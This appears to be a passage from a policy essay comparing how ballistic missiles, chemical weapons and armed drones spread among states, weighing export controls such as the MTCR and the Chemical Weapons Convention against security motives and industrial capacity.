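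States usually start making missiles through this kind of reverse-engineering. *From bottle rockets to tomahawks* (Fahrenkopf, 2018) finds that they learn to make short-range missiles by taking apart ones they have bought. Security threats make them want to, but whether they can depends on their scientists and engineers. Besides the five recognised nuclear powers, the 2001 list includes 28 states with missiles, but fewer than ten of them could develop or even maintain their own.

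### Why long range is harder

A missile has to reach about 1.7 kilometres per second to travel 300 kilometres, and about 7.2 to travel 10,000. The speed a rocket can gain, Δv, depends on the speed of its exhaust, v, and on its weight with full tanks, m₀, and with empty ones, m₁:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

A Scud's fuel produces exhaust at about 2.5 kilometres per second. At that speed, ignoring gravity and air resistance, a missile with a range of 300 kilometres has to be about half propellant by weight. An intercontinental missile built the same way would have to be 94% propellant. The tanks, engine, guidance and warhead together could make up only the remaining 6%, which is impossible with a Scud's steel body.

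Engineers solve the problem by staging, which means stacking one rocket on another and dropping the lower one when it is empty. If each of two stages provides half the required speed, propellant only has to make up about three-quarters of the weight at each ignition. But the stages have to separate cleanly at high speed, and the upper engine has to start in near-vacuum.

Guidance also has to be much more accurate. An error of one metre per second when the engine cuts out moves the point of impact by about 350 metres on a 300-kilometre flight and by about six kilometres on a 10,000-kilometre one. The long-range missile's warhead re-enters the atmosphere with about 18 times as much energy per kilogram as a Scud's, so it needs a heat shield, which a Scud does not. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a state must also switch from steel to light, strong alloys and build a nuclear warhead small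 and sturdy enough for the missile to carry.

A state can put off some of these problems by extending the range of missiles it already has. North Korea's extended-range Scud, with a lighter aluminium body and more propellant, carries 500 kilograms about 1,000 kilometres on a single stage. This approach falls well short of intercontinental range. According to the National Committee on North Korea's *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*, the country reverse-engineered three Soviet engines from the early 1980s onward and tried to base an intercontinental missile on each. The first two attempts failed, and the third led to test flights in 2017. That was some 35 years after North Korea had begun with the Scud, even longer than it took to develop the bomb.

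In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, later the US defense secretary, warned that a country with a well-developed Scud industry could fly an intercontinental missile within about five years of deciding to, and it thought North Korea and Iran had already decided. As the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, neither had done so five years later. North Korea first flew one in 2017. The commission's report had displaced intelligence estimates from 1993 and 1995, which correctly predicted that no new state would field such a missile for 15 years.

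Missiles become difficult to make well below intercontinental range. By 2001 ten states had produced or tested missiles that fly more than 1,000 kilometres: the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran. The Arms Control Association's later inventory lists the same ten. Saudi Arabia, unlike other buyers, has missiles with this range, Chinese models that can fly more than 2,000 kilometres, but it did not learn how to make them from owning them.

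### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The main supplier control on missiles is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven Western powers announced in April 1987 after several years of talks. It is a set of shared export rules rather than a treaty. Its members, now 35, agree to a presumption against exporting any missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Spector (2018) explains in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* that 500 kilograms is the weight of a fairly crude nuclear weapon, and that 300 kilometres is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where the negotiators thought a nuclear war likely. The Scud-B nominally meets both conditions, but according to Karp, the negotiators had given up on containing it before they announced the regime, because too many countries already had it.

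Karp judges the Missile Technology Control Regime by what happened to longer-range programmes. In the late 1980s, roughly a dozen countries were actively considering intercontinental missiles. In 2012 there were four candidates: Iran, North Korea, India and, less certainly, Pakistan. Over the same period, Scud missiles spread to more countries and were used in many wars.

The fall from twelve to four is partly a result of Karp counting governments that were considering missiles, which they could do without building anything. The Carnegie Endowment counted active programmes for intermediate or long-range missiles outside the five recognised nuclear powers, and found six in 1987 and five in 2003. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa had stopped, while Iran, Pakistan and North Korea had started. By that measure the number of programmes barely fell, but the countries running them in 2003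 were poorer and less advanced than those in 1987.

It is hard to say how much the regime influenced the countries that ended their programmes. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq ended their joint Condor II project in 1990, Taiwan dropped a satellite launcher that could have served as a missile the same year, and Brazil and South Africa gave up theirs by 1994. Karp credits a new norm against missile proliferation and the benefits of joining the regime, rather than technical difficulty, since several of these countries went on building space rockets. Brazil, for instance, joined in 1995 after gaining access to American help with its space programme.

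But the countries that stopped were also losing their reasons to want missiles. The Cold War was ending, and Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up their nuclear ambitions at about the same time, which left them with little to put on a long-range missile. Karp accepts that the end of the Cold War and the decline of wars between states played major roles. Spector, who also admires the regime, grants that outside events helped in virtually every success, but thinks the regime let diplomats exploit those events. This more modest claim is easier to defend, but Spector's list of successes is too generous. It includes a Chinese decision in 1992 not to send M-11 missiles to Pakistan, but Karp writes that China supplied them in 1992 and 1993, and the Arms Control Association listed them as operational there in 2001.

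*Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Barkley 2008) statistically analyses data on 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 and finds that countries were more likely to acquire ballistic missiles when more of their neighbours had them. Norms arising from the Missile Technology Control Regime lowered the probability, but not by enough to offset the effect of neighbours' missiles. The study also finds that anti-aircraft missiles encouraged the spread, because ballistic missiles could get through defences that would stop a bomber. The estimate of the regime's effect calls for some caution, since the regime existed for only the last decade of the data and the Cold War ended in the middle of that decade.

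Barkley's result fits the cases well. India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea all had armed rivals nearby, and all five expanded their arsenals while outside the regime. The states that gave up their missile programmes had less to fear or more to gain from good relations with the West. The regime probably sped up their decisions. It also made programmes slower and more expensive for the states that persisted, but I know of none that it stopped when the government was determined to continue.

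The rules also changed how missiles spread. Sales of missiles below the limit remained legal, and the United States sold its short-range ATACMS to Turkey, Greece, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Some states that could not import larger missiles built factories instead. Maitre and Héau see this as proof that the controls work, but also as the reason the controls no longer matter much for Iran or North Korea. Other states turned to cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft and which the regime has restrained much less. India, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan have deployed their own.

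### Rising production in 2025 and 2026

Karp's other explanation for the quiet decades, the decline of wars between states, no longer holds. States now produce and export missiles at much higher rates, according to *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter in the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Current wars are driving the increase, along with governments that want to refill or enlarge their stocks. One-way attack drones are also becoming more like short-range missiles, which makes both harder to regulate. Higher output does not necessarily mean that more states have missiles, since many orders come from states that already have them.

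Some of the reductions made at the end of the Cold War are also being reversed. Under a 1987 treaty with the United States, the Soviet Union destroyed all 660 of its intermediate-range missiles, which fly 3,000 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia now has a new one, the Oreshnik, and SIPRI reports that it has fired Oreshniks with conventional warheads at Ukraine, most recently in May 2026. Russia still has difficulty with intercontinental missiles, even though the Soviet Union invented them, and another test of its new Sarmat failed in 2025.

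## Chemical weapons

On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium, in the first large-scale gas attack. British troops responded with chlorine at Loos five months later, on 25 September. By the end of the war in November 1918, France, Russia, Austria-Hungary, Italy and the United States had also used gas. Chemical weapons had spread to seven states in three and a half years, while nuclear weapons took 29 years to spread to seven states, according to Hymans's dates.

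For measuring how chemical weapons spread, 1915 is a more useful starting date than any earlier one, because other armies set out to copy that year's chlorine attack at Ypres. The chronology of chemical and biological warfare in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)* begins in 429 BC, and French and German troops had both tried irritant gases in the months before Ypres.

| Measure | Chemical weapons |
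|---|---|
| First large-scale use | Germany, April 1915 |
| Second state | Britain, September 1915 |
| First-follower lag | 5 months |
| Ten-year count (1925) | about 6 |
| Twenty-five-year count (1940) | 7 to 11 |
| Holders in 1989 | about 14 |
| Holders in 2010 | about 4 |

The ten-year count is lower than the number of states that had used gas by 1918 because Germany had lost its weapons under the Treaty of Versailles and Austria-Hungary no longer existed. Spain, however, had acquired mustard gas and was using it against rebels in Morocco.

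The counts for 1925 and 1940 are estimates, because the main datasets begin in 1945 or 1946. Seven states almost certainly had chemical weapons in the spring of 1940: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States. Australia, Greece, Hungary and Spain are less certain. According to Poor Toulabi (2021), many European countries had chemical weapons programmes between the wars, often with technology and other help from their neighbours. That dissertation, *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, reviews the evidence on every suspected programme since 1946, and the figures for 1989 and 2010 are based on its dates.

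The number of states with chemical weapons has fallen twice. After the Second World War, the defeated powers lost their stocks and several Allied countries gave theirs up, leaving only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France as certain holders in 1947. The number then rose for four decades and fell again after 1989. These counts include very different programmes. The American programme employed about 3,700 people in the 1950s, while Rhodesia and South Africa mainly wanted poisons for assassinations and fighting guerrillas.

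### Why gas was quick to copy

Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical in 1915, used for bleaching among other things. Germany had the world's largest chemical industry, built mainly on dyes, and the British and French industries were smaller but big enough to produce chlorine for weapons. All three countries therefore had a latent capability before any of them had decided to build a weapon. In the five months between the German chlorine attack at Ypres and its own at Loos, the British army mostly had to work out how to use the gas. It did so imperfectly, and at Loos the wind blew some of the chlorine back onto British troops.

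States took longer to copy a chemical weapon when their industries were not already making the substance. Germany first used mustard gas in July 1917. France took eleven months to respond with its own and Britain took fourteen, although both were by then experienced at gas warfare and badly wanted mustard gas.

Nerve agents took even longer to spread. A German chemist looking for insecticides discovered the first one, tabun, in 1936, and Germany began making it in quantity in 1942. The United States started full-scale production of a related agent, sarin, in 1953. The Allies learned of the German weapons only at the end of the war, which explains some of the eleven-year gap. But even with captured documents and German scientists to help them, the Americans took another eight years. Nerve agents can kill the people making them, and they require specialised plants and chemicals that civilian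 industry uses much less than chlorine.

Poor Toulabi gives dates for both the start of a programme and the first stockpile in ten countries, from Israel in the 1950s to Libya in the 1980s. The median time between the two was five and a half years, close to the median of seven and a half years for the ten successful nuclear projects in Hymans's list. The larger difference is that chemical programmes succeeded more often. Among countries new to chemical weapons after 1946, Chile is the only one in the dataset that started a programme and never had a stockpile, whereas seven of Hymans's 17 nuclear projects had produced no bomb.

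Iraq had the money and motive to develop chemical weapons, but two attempts in the 1970s failed before a third, begun in 1978, succeeded. UN inspectors later estimated that the programme employed 1,500 to 2,000 people between 1981 and 1991. It produced about 130,000 chemical munitions, and Iraq used over 101,000 of them.

An army also has to store and deliver what its factories make. Chemical agents can decay, and they corrode their containers or leak from them. Iraq's nerve agents were impure and did not keep well. On the battlefield, wind and temperature determine where the gas goes, and the attacker's troops need masks, protective clothing and training. A state with a chemical industry could therefore produce some gas within months, but needed years to build a dependable arsenal.

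### Suspected and declared programmes

In the late 1980s American officials warned that chemical weapons were spreading rapidly, especially among poor countries, where they were supposed to be a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. Their figures were hard to reconcile. In 1989 William Burns, who headed the US arms control agency, told the Senate that around 20 states had a large enough chemical industry to make a militarily significant quantity of the weapons, but that only five or six had done so. Later that year Richard Clarke, an assistant secretary of state, told a conference that 22 states had chemical weapons in their inventories, ready for use. Within days he described the same 22 as states that either had the weapons or could have them.

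Only eight states have declared a stockpile under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997: the United States, Russia, India, South Korea, Albania, Libya, Iraq and Syria.

The difference between the 22 suspected states and the eight that declared stockpiles exaggerates the error. Some suspects, including Iran, South Africa and Yugoslavia, had got rid of their weapons before they had to declare anything. China, France and Britain declared old production plants but no stockpile. Other suspects never joined the convention, including Egypt and North Korea, which have not signed it, and Israel, which has signed but not ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*.

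The American estimates fit Poor Toulabi's own dates better than the dissertation suggests. In 1991 the director of US naval intelligence, Thomas Brooks, told Congress that at least 14 countries outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact had an "offensive chemical warfare" capability. By Poor Toulabi's dates, eleven such countries had chemical weapons that year, so Brooks's estimate was too high but not absurd.

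The published lists of countries were much less reliable. In 2014 Horowitz and another political scientist, Vipin Narang, published a dataset based largely on American government information. It lists 33 countries as having pursued chemical weapons between 1945 and 2000. Poor Toulabi finds only 17 between 1946 and 2010, and rejects about twenty of the earlier cases, most of them developing countries. Several of these cases relied mainly or entirely on a table from a US congressional office. The office had only recorded which countries other publications named, and had warned readers not to treat the table as authoritative. Afghanistan was listed as pursuing chemical weapons from 1982 to 1994, although the main allegation was that it had let Soviet forces keep and use Soviet chemical weapons on its territory.

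Official assessments of single countries could be just as unreliable. A US intelligence report covering early 2000 said that Iran had made and stockpiled several thousand tons of chemical weapons. Later reports weakened this to "likely has" and then "may have", and from 2004 they no longer mentioned a stockpile. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons that Iraq had destroyed in 1991.

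Some real stockpiles also went unreported. India and Pakistan jointly declared in 1992 that neither had chemical weapons, but India declared a stockpile five years later. Albania joined the convention in 1994 but did not acknowledge its 16 tonnes of mustard agent until 2003. It appears in neither dataset, although it is one of the few countries whose possession is undisputed. Poor Toulabi's stricter standard of evidence removes false accusations, but it probably also excludes some states that kept their weapons secret.

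American analysts seem to have treated the ability to build chemical weapons as a sign that a state would build them, the same mistake they had made with nuclear weapons. The mistake was easier to make with chemical weapons because any country with a sizeable chemical industry has some of the means to produce them. Officials may also have found the high estimates convenient, because the United States had begun to rebuild its own chemical arsenal a few years earlier.

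### Destroying the stockpiles

The convention requires its members to destroy their chemical weapons under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, according to the OPCW figure cited in *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States* (Nayan, 2023). Russia and the United States owned more than nine-tenths of it.

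Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. The United States needed several extensions and destroyed its last declared munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, as OPCW (2023) confirmed. The munition was a rocket filled with sarin, according to *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023). By then the Chemical Weapons Convention had been in force for 26 years, longer than the time between the 1915 gas attack at Ypres and the spring of 1940.

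Japan left large numbers of chemical munitions in China at the end of the Second World War and is responsible for destroying them, but some still remain. In November 2026 China complained that Japan had missed its deadlines, as Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reports.

### Syria and other violations

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, in the Damascus suburbs, nearly led to an American military strike. By the following year, the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. Koblentz (2026) writes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that President Bashar al-Assad nevertheless kept using chemical weapons.

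Most of the later attacks used chlorine, which no treaty could realistically ban. The convention therefore treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone intends to use it to harm people, but allows chlorine for purposes such as water treatment. Inspectors can count and destroy sarin rockets, but a country with an ordinary chemical industry can still carry out a chlorine attack like the one in 1915.

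Assad's government had also hidden part of its stockpile. OPCW inspectors had doubted its declaration for years but could prove little until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 a team found extensive documents and undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

The new government has cooperated. In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights, which it had suspended in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November, according to the Syrian state news agency (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle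 l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

Russia's compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention is in doubt. Attackers used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in Russia in 2020. Western governments blame the Russian state, which denies responsibility. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, says the attack in England renewed concern that Russia had not declared all its chemical weapons. At the 2021 conference of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), 55 member states issued a joint statement about Navalny's poisoning, according to The Trench's *OPCW*.

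Since then the accusations have multiplied. OPCW analysis found a riot-control gas in samples from the front lines in Ukraine in 2024 and again in 2025. Police may use such gases, but the convention forbids them as a method of warfare. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other. In 2025 the United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denies. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (October 2025), the head of the OPCW expressed great concern about the growing number of allegations worldwide.

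### Why the number of holders fell

According to Poor Toulabi's dates, 14 states gave up chemical weapons between 1957 and 2004. Nine of them did so before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, so its inspections cannot have caused most of the decline.

States, particularly the great powers, have forgone chemical weapons in good part because of their low military value. Gas caused only about 1% of military deaths in the First World War, because armies soon had masks. In the Second World War both sides in Europe had large stocks but neither used them in battle, in part because each expected the other to retaliate and knew the other was prepared. Britain gave up its chemical weapons in the 1950s, just after acquiring nuclear ones, as its budget and defence priorities changed.

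But gas remained useful against people without protection. Italy used it in Ethiopia, Japan in China, and Iraq against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population. Iraq gave up its arsenal after losing a war, and there is no sign that it had come to see gas as useless. South Africa's outgoing white government closed its programme before majority rule, partly to keep the next government from getting it. Yugoslavia's generals closed theirs as the country fell apart. All three states lost the regime or the security that their programmes were meant to protect.

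The norm against gas was weak on its own for most of the twentieth century. A declaration of 1899 banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, but Germany released gas from cylinders at Ypres. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using chemical weapons but not owning them, and Italy and Iraq broke it. The Chemical Weapons Convention had more influence because it banned possession for everyone, including the superpowers. France gave up its stockpile in 1988 because it intended to join, five years before the treaty opened for signature. China, India, South Korea and the United States ended their possession when they joined, in the sense that they declared what they had and accepted supervision.

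Poor Toulabi compared combinations of conditions across countries and found that membership of the convention was sufficient by itself to end possession. This result is partly circular because, in the dataset, possession ends once a state has declared its weapons and put them under international supervision, which the convention requires new members to do. Governments that had already decided to disarm were also the most likely to join. Better evidence of the convention's influence is that, as far as Poor Toulabi can tell, no additional state has started a chemical weapons programme since the 1980s, although the necessary industry has spread to many more countries.

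Inspection probably did the least to make governments give up their weapons, though it gave the United States and Russia good evidence that the other was destroying its stockpile. The OPCW makes routine visits and investigates alleged attacks, and a member can demand a challenge inspection of another member at short notice (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Libya and Syria both kept undeclared weapons through years of inspections, and these came to light only after their rulers fell, in Libya's case in 2011.

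The search for Syria's remaining chemical weapons now depends on a cooperative government and foreign funding. In October 2026, Koblentz reported that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

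## Armed drones

On 21 February 2001 an American Predator fired a Hellfire missile at a tank on an air force base in Nevada, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *On This Day in History* (2026). The CIA used a Predator armed with Hellfires in combat on 7 October, at the start of the war in Afghanistan. The strike failed to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, as *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* recounts. Israel probably followed in 2004, and Britain began flying American-made Reapers of its own in 2007.

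| Measure | Armed MALE drones |
|---|---|
| First test | United States, February 2001 |
| Second state | Israel, about 2004 |
| First-follower lag | about 3 years |
| Ten-year count (early 2011) | 3 |
| Holders at the end of 2015 | about 10 |
| Holders at the end of 2020 | about 21 |
| Twenty-five-year count (early 2026) | about 50 |

Most of these figures come from the delivery and service dates in the Drone Wars list, which are often approximate. The list has no date for China, but *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) also counts only the United States, Britain and Israel before 2011, so China probably acquired armed drones later. It finds that 18 more states had acquired them by 2019, a slightly faster rise than the Drone Wars dates give.

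The list has 54 entries, but it runs to November 2026 and so includes Malaysia, which received its first drone in April, two months after the 25-year mark. Without Malaysia and the doubtful cases of Somalia, Libya and Jordan, the count is 50. Drone Wars names eight more states close to having armed drones, including Canada, India and South Korea. It excludes one-way attack drones and unarmed surveillance drones, so Taiwan's new American aircraft do not count.

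The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), records 633 transfers of military drones of every size, armed and unarmed, between 1995 and September 2023. It does not show how many states hold drones, because it omits states that make their own and counts a state again each time it buys. For armed drones, it lists 69 sales by Türkiye, China and the United States to 40 countries since 2018. Drone Wars counts only about two dozen new holders in that period. Many of the 40 were repeat buyers, and CNAS includes deals still under way.

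The ranking of exporters also depends on whether one counts agreements or aircraft. Türkiye is the top supplier to Africa by number of agreements, with 32, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts*. China leads by number of aircraft, with 587 to Türkiye's 291, according to data summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Africa's Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (2026), though the dataset goes back to 1980.

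### How American restraint opened the market

The Missile Technology Control Regime covers drones as well as missiles. It sets a presumption against exporting either if it can carry a payload of at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and this includes unarmed drones. The United States placed the Reaper in this category and sold it to very few allies.

This restraint may have worked for the first ten years, when hardly any other country had armed drones to sell, but it mattered much less once China had them. Eleven of the 18 states that acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019 bought them from China, while the United States exported them only to France, according to Horowitz and colleagues. China is not a member of the regime, although it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. Türkiye is a member, but its TB2 drone carries far less than 500 kilograms. By 2021 Türkiye had overtaken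 China as the largest supplier of military drones. CNAS attributes this to fast delivery and to publicity from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

Turkish drones are also cheap. Croatia agreed in 2024 to pay about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, and received the first a year later. Canada's 2023 contract for eleven American SkyGuardians is worth $1.8 billion, roughly ten times as much per aircraft. Deliveries should begin in 2028. The SkyGuardian is much larger and more capable, but a government fighting lightly armed insurgents may not need one.

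The United Arab Emirates bought armed drones from every supplier that would sell them. It acquired Chinese drones in 2015. The United States approved a sale of armed Reapers in 2020 but paused it the following year. By September 2022, Türkiye had delivered 20 TB2s.

CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* concludes that American restraint in selling armed drones did not significantly slow their spread, because buyers could go to China or Israel. This fits the years after 2011 but overlooks the decade before, when the number of states that had them barely changed. Restraint may also have encouraged other states to make their own. Türkiye was still trying to buy Reapers in 2016, according to The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016). It might have developed its own drones anyway, but it would have had less reason to if American ones had been readily available.

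From 2017 the United States proposed that the Missile Technology Control Regime ease its limits for slower drones, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) describes. In July 2020 it announced, without waiting for the other members to agree, that it would treat selected drones flying no faster than 800 kilometres per hour as a less sensitive category. The Biden administration kept this policy, but the United States still rarely exported armed drones. In September 2025 the State Department began to review drone exports as it reviews sales of crewed fighter aircraft, case by case and without a presumption of refusal.

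The United States reinterpreted the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to speed up drone sales, which could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. An American official told Reuters that the aim was to become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China" (quoted in Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could make it easier to loosen them for missiles later.

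In 2016 the Obama administration proposed global standards for exporting armed drones, and 53 countries agreed to discuss them. The talks produced nothing, and China never joined, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones*. Ten years later, SIPRI finds there is still no binding instrument devoted to armed drones.

### Buying and building

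The Drone Wars entries make it possible to sort the 54 states by where their first armed drones came from.

| First source | States |
|---|---|
| Türkiye | 27 |
| China | 10 |
| United States | 6 |
| Israel | 1 |
| Own design | 6 |
| Adapted foreign design, or several suppliers at once | 4 |

The six states with their own designs are the United States, Israel, China, Iran, Türkiye and Russia. Six states had also built nuclear weapons 25 years after the first test, so armed drones have spread no faster than nuclear weapons when measured by the number of states that make them. This comparison slightly understates how easily drones spread, because Britain and Germany could buy them and had less reason to build their own. However, several states that did try to build them failed.

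India worked on an armed drone for more than a decade before its government ended the project in January 2024. India can make missiles that fly 5,000 kilometres, but unlike Togo, it has no armed medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drone. In October 2024 it signed a contract for 31 American drones, due for delivery in 2029, but a trade dispute with Washington has since put the deal in question. Indonesia cancelled its own drone, the Black Eagle, in 2022 after at least seven years of work. By then its air force was flying Chinese CH-4s, and it has since ordered Turkish aircraft. France spent about 15 years on programmes to imitate American and Israeli surveillance drones before it bought Reapers in 2013.

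Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and was using them against Armenian forces that autumn. Drone Wars suspects that Turkish contractors flew them, since a few months is very little time to train crews. If so, Azerbaijan relied on hired crews during the war and could operate the drones itself only afterwards. Niger signed a contract in November 2021 and had six TB2s by the following May, but sources told French media that it was still training pilots and image analysts and building a base.

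Buying can be slow too. Malaysia waited almost three years for its first Turkish Anka, partly because its crews first trained in Türkiye.

Some countries that buy armed drones now want to make them. Türkiye has agreed to produce drones jointly with Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan, and Serbia opened a plant in September 2026 to assemble Israeli ones. Assembling a foreign design falls far short of developing a new one, but it gives a country trained workers and a supply of spare parts, and makes it harder for the exporter to cut the country off.

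### One-way and first-person-view drones

The larger one-way attack drones can travel hundreds of kilometres before exploding on their target. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small aircraft, often with four rotors, that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Most carry a small explosive charge over a few kilometres. Counting the states that hold such weapons would be a poor measure of their spread, because anyone who can buy a hobby drone and attach a grenade has a crude version.

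One-way drones have existed since the late 1980s, but few governments took much interest until Azerbaijan used them successfully in 2020. Iran then became a leading exporter. CNAS lists Russia and Tajikistan among Iran's customers, along with Hezbollah, the Houthis and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. SIPRI's *Trends in international arms transfers, 2025* (2026) estimates that Iran's exports of major arms of all kinds were almost five times as large in 2021–25 as in the previous five years. Russia received 73% of them, and the Houthis 9%.

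According to SIPRI data reported in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026), the United States and Iran account for 86% of the world's military drone exports. Türkiye leads in sales of armed medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones but can account for at most 14% of the total, probably because small and one-way drones, which armies use up by the thousand, make up most of the exports.

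Ukraine has shown how quickly a country can expand production of small drones. In 2022, seven companies produced about 5,000 drones. By 2025, more than 500 companies were producing 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. The growth depended on commercial parts. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, warns that Ukraine's industry still relies heavily on Chinese sensors, motors and battery cells.

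China therefore has more influence over small drones than the missile regime ever had over large ones. In August 2026 it tightened its controls on drones, key components and related technology bound for the United States, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). Such controls can slow a military that needs millions of motors, but they are much less likely to stop a group that needs twenty, which it can buy in small lots through ordinary shops and intermediaries.

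Armed groups in nine African countries have acquired and used military drones, according to the Africa Center. In February 2025, the jihadist coalition JNIM reportedly used FPV drones to drop plastic bottles packed with explosives on army positions at Djibo in Burkina Faso. Groups with a state sponsor can get much better equipment. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary side in Sudan's civil war, have Chinese CH-4s. These are large enough for the Drone Wars list, but the list includes only drones owned by states.

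Drones have not always helped such groups much. Islamic State used many small drones in Syria, but Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) find in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that these did limited damage to Russian forces and were easy to neutralise. They also note that the group did not turn to military drones to save itself when it was losing its territory.

### Do skills and infrastructure spread with the aircraft?

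The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who contributed to that study, had argued in a 2016 *Security Studies* article, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, that governments worried too much about the spread of drones. They argued that building advanced drones takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries, and that using them effectively takes organisations and infrastructure that are also hard to acquire. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt such aircraft.

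*Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016) describes what this support involves. A single Reaper or Global Hawk (a large surveillance drone) needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground. Long flights need communications satellites, and a military satellite programme costs billions of dollars. Commanders also need time to learn how to use drones. Israel had flown them since the 1970s but learned to use them fully only after it performed poorly against Hezbollah in 2006.

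In The Diplomat, the Gillis compared counting drones without considering the support they need to counting trains without looking at the railway network. They predicted that only the richest and most advanced states would field drones that could affect the global balance of power, and that poor countries' drones would not promote regional instability.

The failures in India and Indonesia support the Gillis' first claim, but Türkiye's experience does not. The Gillis wrote in May 2016 that Türkiye had not yet managed to produce its own version of the Predator. The Turkish army had received its first TB2s two months earlier and was using them against Kurdish militants by September. The TB2 is lighter than a Predator, so the statement may have been literally true, but most buyers turned out not to need a Predator.

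In their second claim, they underrated how much of the supporting organisation an exporter can sell. A typical TB2 package contains six aircraft, ground control stations, video terminals and support equipment. Crews need months of training to use it effectively, and the exporter often supplies that too. Qatar's pilots trained for four months, and the manufacturer promised two more years of support. Jane's, a defence publisher, reported that Chad's Turkish Ankas have bulges for satellite antennas, which would let them reach the far north of the country from the capital without Chad having a satellite programme of its own. Such buyers could lose much of the capability if the exporter withdrew, but until then they can carry out strikes.

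*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* puts more weight on air defence. Early in the 2020 war, Azerbaijan's drones destroyed about sixty Armenian air defence systems, though some of the same drone types had been shot down in Libya and Syria. The study attributes the difference to Armenia's missile batteries, which mostly dated from the 1960s and 1970s, its poorly skilled crews, and gaps in the ranges and altitudes its defences covered. In Syria's Idlib province, Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed Syrian air defences, and used drones to strike or to direct artillery. Türkiye abruptly lost its advantage when the Syrians switched from phones to paper.

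Ethiopia's use of drones is hard to reconcile with the Gillis' forecast, though it fits their account of when drones work. In 2021 Tigrayan forces advanced to within 200 kilometres of Addis Ababa. The government, one of the poorest in the world, acquired drones from the Emirates, Iran, Türkiye and China and used them in a counteroffensive. By 2022 its troops had surrounded the Tigrayan capital, and the Tigrayans agreed to a ceasefire and to disarm. The Tigrayans had no drones and little air defence, and the Gillis thought ordinary states could use drones against such opponents. Many current wars are fought against similar opponents, so drones that would be useless against NATO can still determine who governs a country.

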